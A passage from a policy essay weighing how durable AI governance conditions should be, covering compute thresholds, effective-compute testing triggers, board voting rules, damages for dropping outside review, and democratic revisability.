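Making a rule hard for officials to drop also makes it hard for them to correct if it turns out to be a bad one. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The ban also covered some pesticide residues. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the rule began to apply to substances that posed almost no risk. In 1987, the National Research Council warned that it could block newer pesticides while older and more dangerous ones stayed in use. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

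AI rules will probably go out of date much faster. President Biden's 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A threshold fixed at that number in 2026 could soon miss dangerous models and hold up harmless ones. It could also make the project less safe, for example by delaying the replacement of a model known to be flawed.

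Some measures should last longer than others, and Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute," which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. In 2025, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A rule based on growth since the last review does not require guessing today which models will be dangerous in 2030, though it still requires good tests.

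It is safer to lock in who decides and what happens if they fail to decide, and to leave the technical details to them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a simple majority of the board, instead of the usual supermajority, could approve new tests or change reporting rules. This would let the board correct mistakes without going back to Congress. But it would also let a board full of the president's allies quietly weaken the rules, so the board should have to publish its reasons and perhaps wait 60 days before loosening a threshold.

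Damages let the state end a condition that turns out to be a serious mistake, which makes up for some of their weakness. Suppose the state must pay 8 if it drops the outside review. It will keep the review if dropping it would save only 6, but if the review turns out to cost the state 20, officials can pay the 8 and end it. With a divided key, the state can't pay its way out, and one stubborn holder could keep a bad rule in place for years. However, officials who underestimate the danger will also think the review is a serious mistake, and they will pay to end it just when it is needed.

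Lasting conditions can also be undemocratic, because a condition that a company won from a desperate government in 2027 could still bind voters in 2035 who had no say in it. Congress should therefore be able to change any of these conditions by an ordinary public vote. This would make the conditions less secure, but officials would still have to argue for changes openly, and most of the failures described above happened because they did not have to.
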